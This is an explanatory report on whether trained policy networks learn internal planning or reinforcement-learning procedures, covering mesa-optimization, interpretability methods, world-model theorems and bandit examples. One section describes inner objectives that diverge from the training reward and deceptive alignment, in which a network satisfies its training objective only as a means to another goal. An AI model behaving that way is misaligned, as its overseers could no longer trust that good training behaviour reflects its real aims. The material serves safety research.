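# Planning and reinforcement learning algorithms inside trained policy networks

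## What it means for a policy network to plan or to learn internally

A policy network is a neural network that takes in observations and outputs actions, or probabilities over actions. Such networks play board games, steer robots and, as language models, write text and operate computers. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its choices score well. The rules by which the network chooses are determined by those numbers rather than written by the engineers. In principle, training could produce a general procedure, such as one that works out the consequences of several moves before making one, or one that gets better at an unfamiliar game as rewards come in. Theory and experiments can both help establish whether this happens, but interpreting the experiments requires clear criteria for what counts as such a procedure.

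### Rewards, values and weights

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, such as a single game. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

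The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

A network's weights are the strengths of its connections. Outer training, usually gradient descent on reward, changes them slowly over many episodes, and after training they normally stay fixed. The network's activations are the intermediate results it computes from each input, and they change at every step. A trained network could carry out a procedure, called an inner algorithm, in its activations while its weights stay fixed, just as a pocket calculator does long division without any change to its circuits.

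Reinforcement learning methods are either model-based or model-free. In a model-based system, the designers build in a model of the environment, or a component that learns one, along with a procedure for using it. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, for example, learns a model and runs a tree search over it before each move. In model-free training, the designers supply neither a model nor a procedure for using one. The label describes only what the designers supply, so it leaves open whether the trained network contains a model or planning procedure of its own, which is the subject of this report.

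Many model-free methods learn values by temporal-difference learning, which *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) calls the canonical algorithm of its kind. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the learner computes an error and then corrects its estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the old prediction V(s). The reward and next-state value together give a slightly better prediction than V(s) because they include one step of real experience. The update adds αδ to V(s), where the step size α is a small positive fraction, so the estimate rises if things went better than predicted and falls if they went worse.

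### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a room with two doors, and the discount factor γ is 1. The left door gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a room with a value of 0. The right door gives no immediate reward but leads to a room with a value of 5.

A greedy rule picks the action with the best immediate score, so it goes left. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) formalises this rule as a policy that maximises a step-by-step score and ignores everything downstream. A planner adds up each route, gets 1 + 0 on the left and 0 + 5 on the right, and goes right. (With discounting the right-hand route is worth 5γ, so a planner prefers it whenever γ exceeds 0.2.)

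An agent that follows a memorised table also goes right. Temporal-difference learning can fill in the table without planning, by giving each door a score. Suppose the right door's score starts at 0, the far room already has its correct value of 5, and α is 0.1. The first trip gives δ = 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 and raises the door's score to 0.5. The second gives δ = 4.5 and raises it to 0.95. The third raises it to about 1.36, above the left door's 1, and from then on the agent goes right.

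Now suppose the far room changes from 5 to −5, and the agent can see this from the starting room. The planner recomputes, gets −5 on the right, and goes left. The table, with its entries fixed, still sends the agent right. If outer training were still running, it would correct the table, but only after the agent had made several losing trips. The first trip lowers the stored value of the far room but doesn't change the door's score, because the table still held the room's old value when the agent walked through the door. With α = 0.1, it takes fourteen losing trips for the right door's score to drop below 1.

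The planner and the table behave identically before the change, so watching them succeed can't distinguish them. The change reveals the difference, but a network could also switch correctly without planning. If its training included far rooms showing −5, it might have a stored entry for that case. Or it might follow the rule "take the door with the larger number behind it". This rule is a heuristic, meaning that it maps features of the present situation to an action without predicting consequences. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, uses the word in an older and nearly opposite sense, for the hand-made features that guide a search through a game tree, as in the chess computer Deep Blue. Harder and stranger tests rule out more heuristics, but rarely all of them.

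Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same point with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did the searching, and the cap itself runs no such procedure. On their account, whether something optimizes depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs.

### A ladder of claims

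"The network plans" can mean several things, some much stronger claims than others. For a network that faces the two doors, they differ as follows.

| Claim | What would have to be true inside the network |
|---|---|
| It has a world model | It holds information from which it follows that the right door leads to the far room and what that room is worth |
| It represents a future action | In the starting room, its activations already carry the move it will make in the far room |
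| It looks ahead | That representation of the far room, or of the move there, helps to cause the choice of door now |
| It searches | It works out both routes, scores each and outputs the first step of the better one |
| It searches for an explicit objective | The scores come from a representation of what counts as good, which the search consults |

A network can satisfy one row of the table without satisfying every row above it. For example, a network that had memorised "right, then forward" would represent a future action but might have no world model. Still, evidence is harder to collect for the lower rows, and it is easy to find evidence for one row and claim the next.

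The hardest distinction to draw is between representing a future action and looking ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its activations could probably be used to predict numbers far down the sequence, even though the task needs no planning. They therefore require two causal conditions. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to write a lead-up that fits it. For example, a model continues the prompt "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may well represent "Austin" early and output the word because of that representation. But "is" would have come next whatever the capital, so the second condition fails. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a researcher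 can detect, from "causally active planning sites", which change what the model goes on to write.

A network can look ahead without searching, because it can follow a single plan without comparing it with others. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They define a plan as a sequence of intended actions, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by predicted outcome and picks the best. They consider it established that their network forms plans, and likely but unproven that it searches. A later study of such a network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), lists the parts that a search algorithm needs, each of which researchers can look for: a representation of states, a transition model for what each action leads to,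 a rule for which states to expand next, and a value function for choosing among the finished plans.

Considering several candidates is not enough for planning either. Beam search, a common method, keeps a handful of partial plans (eight by default in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*) and ranks them by the scores collected so far. It can therefore discard a plan whose reward comes late before reaching that reward.

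### Two definitions

Hubinger and colleagues use the criterion in the bottom row of the table. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it is the base optimizer. A purely tabular model, which stores a separate answer for each input, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

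They insist on the objective because it could differ from the training reward. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network that searched for red things would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door, while a lookup table would more likely wander aimlessly.

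Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to test whether a model-free agent plans. The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning requires an explicit world model, which would have ruled their agent out. They instead require that the agent form plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. The agent can make these predictions in any way. They argue that this stays close to older usage. In classical AI, planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal, and neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. They leave out "background planning", in which a system uses a world model during training to improve its policy and then acts without it.

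A network that drafts a route for a box, detects that a wall blocks it and redraws the route meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. Whether it is also a mesa-optimizer depends on whether redrawing counts as search and whether anything inside the network amounts to an objective. Neither question has a sharp test, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. Their search space need not consist of action sequences, so a network that tuned an internal estimate until it fitted the rewards seen so far could count as an optimizer without forming any plan. Proof that a network plans in Bush and colleagues' sense is therefore not proof that it is a mesa-optimizer, although readers of this literature often infer one from the other.

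### Learning without changing weights

A learned reinforcement learning algorithm is an inner algorithm that improves behaviour using rewards already received, while the network's weights stay fixed. Planning instead relies on predicted consequences. The two-door example distinguishes them if the change in the far room's reward to −5 is hidden from the network. A planner with an outdated model still enters the far room, and will do so again next time unless information about the −5 is retained. If a network with frozen weights goes right once or twice, then switches to the left door and stays with it, it has done something that neither that planner nor the fixed table can do.

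The simplest example is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out and has to balance trying them against exploiting the best so far. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a solution in which the player keeps a belief state, a running probability distribution over each machine's payout rate. If a machine either pays or doesn't, the player only needs to track its wins and plays. If the player initially considers every payout rate equally likely, the estimated rate is (wins + 1) / (plays + 2), which gives 0.67 after three wins in four plays and 0.5 for an untried machine. Only the counts change during play, so a network could hold them in its activations and the formula in its weights.

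The inner algorithm might take other forms. The network could compute something like δ in its activations and use it to correct an internal value estimate step by step. It could also follow a crude rule such as "repeat an action if it was rewarded, otherwise switch", which satisfies the bare definition. Or it might use early rewards only to recognise which of a few memorised tasks it is facing. So the claim that a network has learned to do reinforcement learning is not very informative until someone specifies which procedure it has learned.

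Researchers have deliberately trained networks to do this through meta-reinforcement learning, in which outer training runs over many different tasks and rewards a network for learning each new one quickly. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described two such projects, by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues, as the closest thing to mesa-optimizers that existed at the time. When a network improves by using a record of past rewards in its input, researchers usually call this in-context reinforcement learning. A network could also combine learned reinforcement learning with planning, by inferring from rewards what the far room is worth and then using that value to plan.

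### Where the information can persist

A policy without memory outputs the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same observation. It may still plan, if it can do the computation in a single pass through the network. But it cannot learn from a reward unless its later observations contain information about that reward. With persistent memory, a policy can store that information itself.

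A recurrent network passes a set of activations, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. The hidden state has a fixed size, so the network must compress its history to fit. Designers typically reset this state when a new episode starts. A network with a context window instead receives past observations, actions and rewards as input each time it acts. Nothing is lost until the window fills up, but storage and computation grow with the length of the history. An agent can also write text notes to a file or database and read them back later, possibly in a different episode. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described networks that store state across episodes as "completely hypothetical". Language-model agents now routinely keep information across episodes in saved notes, though the notes are stored outside the network.

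A network can use memory for planning or for learning. Its hidden state might carry a half-finished plan, a running record of rewards, or both, so showing that a network depends on its memory does not show what the memory is for. Researchers can read written notes directly, but they need tools to interpret a hidden state or whatever a network computes from its context window.

### Four research tools

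A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations g by a learned vector w for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score w·g. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. The probe may also compute the answer itself, which is why Bush and colleagues kept their smallest probes to 160 parameters and compared them with probes given only the raw puzzle board. If a linear probe fails, the information could still be present in a form that no linear classifier can read.

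Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in part of its activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as the two doors with the far room's value set to 5 and then to −5, and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the chosen door changes, the copied activations carry some difference between the two inputs that the rest of the network uses. The test doesn't identify that difference, which could be the room's value or just a "go left" decision that some heuristic computed earlier.

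In an ablation, the researcher removes a component or sets it to zero and sees what the network can no longer do. This can show that the component matters for a behaviour in the intact network. But ablation can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role, so controls are essential; Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally hurt their models too. If performance survives, another part of the network may have taken over the component's role.

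Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, often one found by a probe, to see whether behaviour follows. Bush and colleagues simply added the probe's vector to the activations at one square of the board. Too small a push does nothing, and too large a push drives the activations into a range that never occurs in normal operation, where odd behaviour means little. Taufeeque and colleagues ran into this when adding a fixed multiple of the probe vector p made their agent act at random. They switched to the smallest change that lifts the probe's score to a target level c:

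h′ = h + p · max(0, c − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The intervention leaves the activations h unchanged if the score h·p already reaches c, and otherwise moves them along p just far enough to reach it. If this push makes an agent take a different route many steps later, and a random push of the same size does not, that is strong evidence that the representation guides behaviour. A change in only the next action is weaker evidence, because the push may have affected the output directly rather than a plan. An agent that follows a planted route acts on plans, but it may never have compared that route with another, so even the stronger result does not prove that the agent searches.

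## Theoretical reasons to expect, or not expect, learned planning

Planning takes computation at the moment of choice, which a network can skip if it has already learned the right answers. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the most detailed early account of when training should produce a network that works out answers rather than storing them. They wrote about mesa-optimizers, which need an explicit objective as well as a search, but much of their reasoning applies to any network that plans. They offered theoretical considerations instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed.

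### Where the work gets done

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesise that reaching a given level of performance in an environment takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from outer training selecting finely tuned weights or from the trained network selecting finely tuned actions as it runs.

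A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network can learn to play it without learning to search. In 2019, engineers also used vastly more computation to train most networks than to run them, so it was generally better to do the optimization during training and end up with a bundle of heuristics. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this amortised optimization, in which a system learns a mapping from inputs to solutions. A direct optimizer instead assesses particular courses of action when it receives an input.

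Varied environments favour direct optimization, because a search only has to find a good action for the present situation, while a heuristic learned in training has to work in every situation the network will meet. A searching network can also adapt to a new situation at once, as the planner with the two doors did. Hubinger and colleagues cite Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs of the time used learned heuristics to guide a hand-written tree search. They guessed that a plain model-free network would have to learn something like tree search to play chess well.

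### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn this argument into a small model. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Outer training has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) of them to build an inner optimizer that contributes x bits in each situation. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which training has to divide among the N situations. The inner optimizer doesn't have to divide anything, because it applies all x bits to whichever situation comes up. The model assumes that training finds the x with the highest total per situation:

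x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) ≤ P

They leave f unspecified. If, for example, P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x², each extra bit of inner optimization uses more of the budget than the last. The best x is then N/20, up to a maximum of 10, where the inner optimizer uses the whole budget.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total | Total with no inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
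| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 situations the inner optimizer adds 1% to the total, and with 200 it doubles it. The gain is N/40 bits, and it doesn't depend on P until the budget runs out. If P were 100,000 and N were 100, the total would rise only from 1,000 to 1,002.5 bits. So in this model, a larger training budget makes inner optimization matter less.

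The least realistic assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. In Sokoban, for instance, it helps on almost every level to avoid pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target. Suppose that just 5% of the tuning helps in every situation, and training divides the other 95% as before. If the rest of the model is unchanged, the best x never rises above 1, however many situations there are. Shared heuristics can substitute for search, so the number of situations matters less than whether general rules can cover them.

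The smoothness of f(x) also matters. With f(x) = 10x², a small amount of inner optimization requires almost no bits, so including a little is always worthwhile. Suppose training has to use 400 bits before an inner optimizer does anything useful, and 10x² after that. Then no inner optimizer is worthwhile until N reaches 127, when the best x jumps from 0 to about 6. Something like this may be more realistic, since Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a large part of a search algorithm has to be in place before performance improves.

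They also assume that the amount of optimization needed to produce an inner optimizer doesn't depend on N, because a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. They note that the network's computing power limits x. This limit could be tight, because a network that simply compares complete candidates needs 1,024 of them to supply ten bits. They describe the argument as a sketch with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and it shows the direction of one pressure but not how strong that pressure is in a real network.

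### Compression, speed and reachability

A second argument applies even when the training environment doesn't vary. If that environment is one long, complicated maze, a list of every turn is a long description of the solution, but a program that can find a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general maze-solver even though the network sees only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore regard an inner optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it ends up following. The argument requires a task with structure that compression can exploit, so it doesn't apply to classifying random noise.

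Several features of ordinary training could favour compression. Engineers may penalise large weights or make parts of the network share weights, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without these measures. Network size has a mixed effect, because a larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, while a smaller one has less room for separate heuristics, so training must get more performance from each part.

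Search is short to describe but slow to run, so a penalty on running time favours heuristics that training has computed in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Memory makes learned planning more feasible by letting a network spread a calculation over several steps. A planner that engineers build into the system reduces the need for a learned one.

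Gradient descent must also be able to find a planner. It changes the weights in small steps that mostly improve the score, so there has to be a path to the planner along which performance rises more or less steadily. Partial planners that improve slightly on a heuristic would provide such a path, but a good planner may be out of reach if every partial version performs worse than the heuristics it would replace. The assumption that such a path exists is perhaps the weakest part of the case for learned planning, because nobody can list the partial planners and check how well they perform.

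Human evolution is the usual example of an optimization process that produced planners. Hubinger and colleagues offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. But evolution selects DNA, which has to specify a whole brain indirectly, and this bottleneck puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it doesn't have this bottleneck.

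### Why the internal objective matters

The red-door maze illustrates the safety concern: in a new situation, a network may keep its planning skill but use it for something its designers didn't reward. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship between the rewarded objective and the network's own as two nested optimizations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

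Outer training chooses the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective O_base, usually the expected return. In this idealised formulation, the network arrives at that policy by perfectly maximising its own mesa-objective, O_mesa. Outer training scores only behaviour, so any internal objective that produces the same behaviour in training scores equally well.

In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically. Training that selects on behaviour alone therefore cannot favour either network, even though the ten-second delay before the reward shows that the reward depends on the lamp.

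Substitute objectives like button presses, known as proxies, can also save computation. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Similarly, a cleaning robot might have the objective of collecting dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a penalty on running time makes inner optimizers less likely to arise, but makes those that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy that requires little computation.

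The most worrying case that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the training objective well enough to satisfy it as a means to some other goal. This requires much more than the ability to plan a route for a box. They also assume that a system that searches has a coherent objective, though they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

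### The case for general-purpose search

Many objections to learned search are about its inefficiency. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) replies that people who raise them have the wrong kind of search in mind, "babble and prune", which repeatedly generates complete candidates and throws out the bad ones. People planning a trip to the grocery store instead look first for a gap in the calendar, because time is their tightest constraint, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. Similarly, to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the classic route-finding algorithm A* finds routes to places in between and uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which to extend, rather than listing whole routes.

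On this account, a general-purpose search is any process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that the same process works for different goals. It can also call itself. For example, a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, since that is the same sort of problem. So even a network with one overall goal would benefit from a retargetable search, which it could use on every subproblem.

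Search needs good heuristics to be efficient, and storing a separate set for every goal would take a lot of space. johnswentworth offers two answers to this problem. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics, such as problem relaxation. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, and its length is a rough guide to how promising each position is in the real maze. Second, heuristics often depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check the calendar first whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

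The post then argues from compression. If a policy needs fewer parameters, the rest are free to vary, so the policy occupies a larger volume of weight space and training is more likely to find it. Training should therefore favour one general search procedure over many special-purpose ones, provided that the environment is varied and the network can represent the general procedure. In a comment, Thane Ruthenis adds that agents in the real world face a more direct pressure towards search, because they keep meeting problems whose answers they cannot have memorised.

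In a comment under johnswentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, calls problem relaxation a strong argument for it. He accepts the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, and he rejects the argument from compression. Common training methods favour small weights, he argues, which is different from favouring a short program. He also reasons that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replies that favouring small weights and favouring short programs may roughly coincide, and that free directions in the space of weights needn't correspond to individual weights that an engineer could delete.

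Whether to expect learned planning also depends on the architecture. Most language models are transformers, which process an input through a fixed stack of layers. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that information within one pass moves only upwards through the stack, which caps the number of serial steps. The layers also don't normally share weights, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at five different depths, the network has to learn five copies of the evaluator. This weakens the compression argument, because a procedure that is short when written as a loop becomes long when every round needs its own weights. A recurrent network avoids this duplication by reusing its weights at each step. A language model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, so the cap on serial steps applies only to a single pass.

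### Is search a useful thing to look for?

A broader definition of search makes it easier to expect search in trained networks, but we would learn less from finding it. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on johnswentworth's post, objects that the definition seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which produces an answer without weighing any proposals. Narrowing down possibilities also does not by itself make a computation a search. As NicholasKees and janus note, an image classifier narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label, layer by layer, but few people would call it the worrying kind of optimizer.

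A narrow definition has the opposite problem. A researcher who looks for complete candidate plans could miss a network that searches over constraints, such as threats in chess that any successful plan has to deal with. The network might also represent its candidates in a compressed form that no probe detects. Looking for the separate parts of a search avoids committing to either definition, but a network could have several of these parts without having a consistent objective. Finding them would then show how the network selects actions, but not what goal, if any, those actions serve.

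Another objection is that a network's search may contribute little to choosing a plan. With 30 moves and ten options at each, there are 10³⁰ possible plans, so singling out the best takes about 100 bits of information. Comparing a thousand complete plans supplies only about ten of those bits. The other 90 have to come from whatever proposed the thousand plans, which could be heuristics that training has tuned closely to one domain. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who probably isn't running a sophisticated tree search but relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching.

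johnswentworth agrees that generating and testing whole plans scales terribly, and locates most of the work in breaking a large problem into small ones. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a network does that with general machinery or with habits specific to its training domain and goal. The answer affects safety. If general machinery reads its goal from one place, then changing that representation could redirect the whole system. If the old goal has shaped the heuristics that propose options, a new goal would merely select among proposals suited to the old one. The 90 bits above don't settle this, since either source could supply them.

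### What competent behaviour implies about a world model

Any planner needs information about the effects of actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has this information encoded in its policy, regardless of how it was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.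 For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Suppose a researcher wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Both involve returning to s and taking action a ten times, but s′ must follow at most r times in one and more than r times in the other. The agent's choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and the researcher repeats the test with different values of r.

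If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten is 0.38, so a perfect agent goes for "more than two". The chance of at most three is 0.65, so at r = 3 the agent switches. A switch at that point tells the researcher that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more trials narrow the range. An imperfect agent might switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate p̂ less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error stays within this bound:

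|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.051 for goals of depth 201 and 0.016 for depth 2,001. Even with δ = 0.9, when the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the error is at most 0.046 at depth 2,001. Competence at deeper goals can therefore offset a high failure rate. For rare events, the bound is large relative to p, so a competent agent may have learned little about them.

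They also tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

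World models are necessary only for agents whose goals take several steps. A second theorem shows that when a perfect agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, and the same action can be optimal under different transition probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents with stochastic policies, provided δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent allowed to do half as well as the best policy could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound on it is looser than in the original theorem.

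Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. The researcher can ask a deterministic agent to choose between reaching s′ on one try and avoiding it on several tries in a row. With p = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers avoiding s′ three times (a chance of 0.34) to reaching it once (0.30), but prefers reaching it once to avoiding it four times (0.24). These two choices place p between about 0.28 and 0.32.

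The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully observe covers even agents that see nothing useful. It works because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. Once the agent has picked an alternative, it can move at random forever and will eventually take action a in state s often enough to achieve the goal, though it may not be able to tell that it has. Cifuentes remarks that the only "reasoning" comes at the first step, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

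### A world model without planning

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, since training one produces a world model whether or not the designers supply it. They state that their theorem proves the policy contains a world model, but not that the policy uses it to plan. For example, a researcher can recover transition probabilities from Cifuentes's randomly moving agent, which never works out a route.

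The procedure would also recover an accurate p̂ from a lookup table that gives the correct first action for each of the researcher's either-or goals, followed by random movement, although the table never predicts the result of an action. The researcher's procedure infers the probabilities from the choices. Outer training, or whoever filled in the table, found the right choices beforehand.

By Cifuentes's formula, an environment with five states and two actions has on the order of 10¹⁸ goals of depth three, even if each goal has only two alternatives. No network could store a separate answer for each, which favours something more compact than a table. That could be a planner, but it could also be a set of rules that exploit regularities among the goals, and the theorem doesn't distinguish these. Extracting p also doesn't require competence at all those goals. The original proof needs only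 about n well-chosen goals, and a table could easily hold answers for that many.

The theorem also covers fewer networks than readers might expect from its title. A network that has learned only to win at chess or solve Sokoban puzzles doesn't take arbitrary goals as input, so researchers can't offer it the either-or choices. It may still have a world model, but researchers need other methods to find one. To show that the network plans with it, they also need evidence that predicted consequences change what the network does.

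## Theoretical reasons why memory can produce a learned reinforcement learning algorithm

Training can produce a planner only if partial planners improve on the heuristics they would replace, and nobody knows how to check that in general. It is easier to show that training favors a learned reinforcement learning algorithm. In simple tasks, a short calculation gives the size of the advantage, and even a crude learner gets more reward than a network whose actions don't depend on past rewards.

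Suppose a network is trained on many tasks that look the same but reward different actions. Each task lasts several steps, and at each step the network's input includes its last action and the reward that followed. Its memory lasts until the task ends. Outer training runs a batch of these tasks, changes the weights slightly and then draws new tasks. If the left lever gives a reward in one task, the network can use that information only through its activations, because the task ends before the weights change.

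The pressure to learn within a task depends on every part of this set-up. If all the tasks were the same, outer training could store the right action in the weights. If the network could see which task it faced, a heuristic would be enough. If its memory reset after each step, a reward could influence only the next choice.

### A bandit with two arms

The smallest useful example is a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1. A coin toss at the start of each task decides which is the good arm, and it stays good until the task ends. If a network without memory pulls the left arm with probability p, its average reward per pull is

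½[0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] + ½[0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)] = 0.5

The p cancels out. Outer training can make the network favour either arm, but on average this gains nothing.

Now let the network remember one outcome. Suppose that with probability q it repeats an arm that paid and leaves an arm that didn't. Its next pull is then on the good arm with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, and the average reward from that pull is

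0.1 + 0.8(0.1 + 0.8q) = 0.18 + 0.64q

A network that ignores the outcome has q = ½ and earns a reward of 0.5, which rises to 0.82 at q = 1. Every small increase in q raises the reward, so gradient descent has a smooth path that may be missing for learned search. The calculation leaves out that the network must also learn to keep the outcome in memory, which doesn't raise the reward until another part of the network uses it.

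### Why the best policy learns

When tasks differ in ways the network can't see, the best action depends on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. Most details of that history don't matter, though. The optimal policy needs only the current state s and a belief b, which gives each possible task m a probability b(m). After action a produces reward r and a new state s′, Bayes' rule updates the belief in proportion to how well each task predicted what happened:

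b′(m) ∝ b(m) · P(r, s′ | s, a, m)

The value of being in state s with belief b is then

V(s, b) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′, b′)]

Researchers call this the Bayes-adaptive view. It treats the belief about the task as part of the state, which turns a learning problem into an ordinary problem of acting well. A policy that is optimal for this problem automatically learns about its task.

In the two-armed bandit, a win on the left arm multiplies the odds that left is the good arm by 9, and a loss there divides them by 9. Outcomes on the right arm have the opposite effect. The whole history therefore reduces to one whole number, k, the number of outcomes that favour left minus the number that favour right. The odds are 9ᵏ to 1, so the probability that left is good is 0.9 at k = 1 and about 0.988 at k = 2. A network that stored k and pulled the favoured arm would play optimally.

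In this bandit both arms are equally informative, so the player never has to give up reward to gain information. That changes if the player knows that the left arm pays with probability 0.6, while the right arm is equally likely to pay with probability 0.9 or 0.1. A single pull of the right arm is worth only 0.5. With two pulls left, however, trying it first is worth

0.5 + ½(0.82) + ½(0.6) = 1.21

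Pulling left twice has an expected reward of 1.2. With ten pulls, a player who tries the right arm once and stays with it only if that pull wins can expect 6.89, compared with 6 for always pulling left. The Bayes-adaptive formula accounts for this gain because V(s′, b′) includes the value of making better choices later.

Solving the formula exactly involves looking ahead over future beliefs, which resembles planning. But a trained network may not need to look ahead, because outer training could teach it the rule "try the uncertain arm first, and keep choosing it if the rewards are good". The network would then explore sensibly without predicting what it might learn.

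### Several algorithms, one record

Many procedures can produce the same early choices. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. Value learning keeps an estimate for each arm and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each reward. If the estimates start at 0.5, all the procedures in the table below stay after a first win and switch after a first loss. Some of them choose differently after longer sequences of outcomes from the same arm.

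| Procedure | After win, win, loss | After four wins, then three losses |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Stays (belief 0.9) | Stays (belief 0.9) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Switches | Switches |
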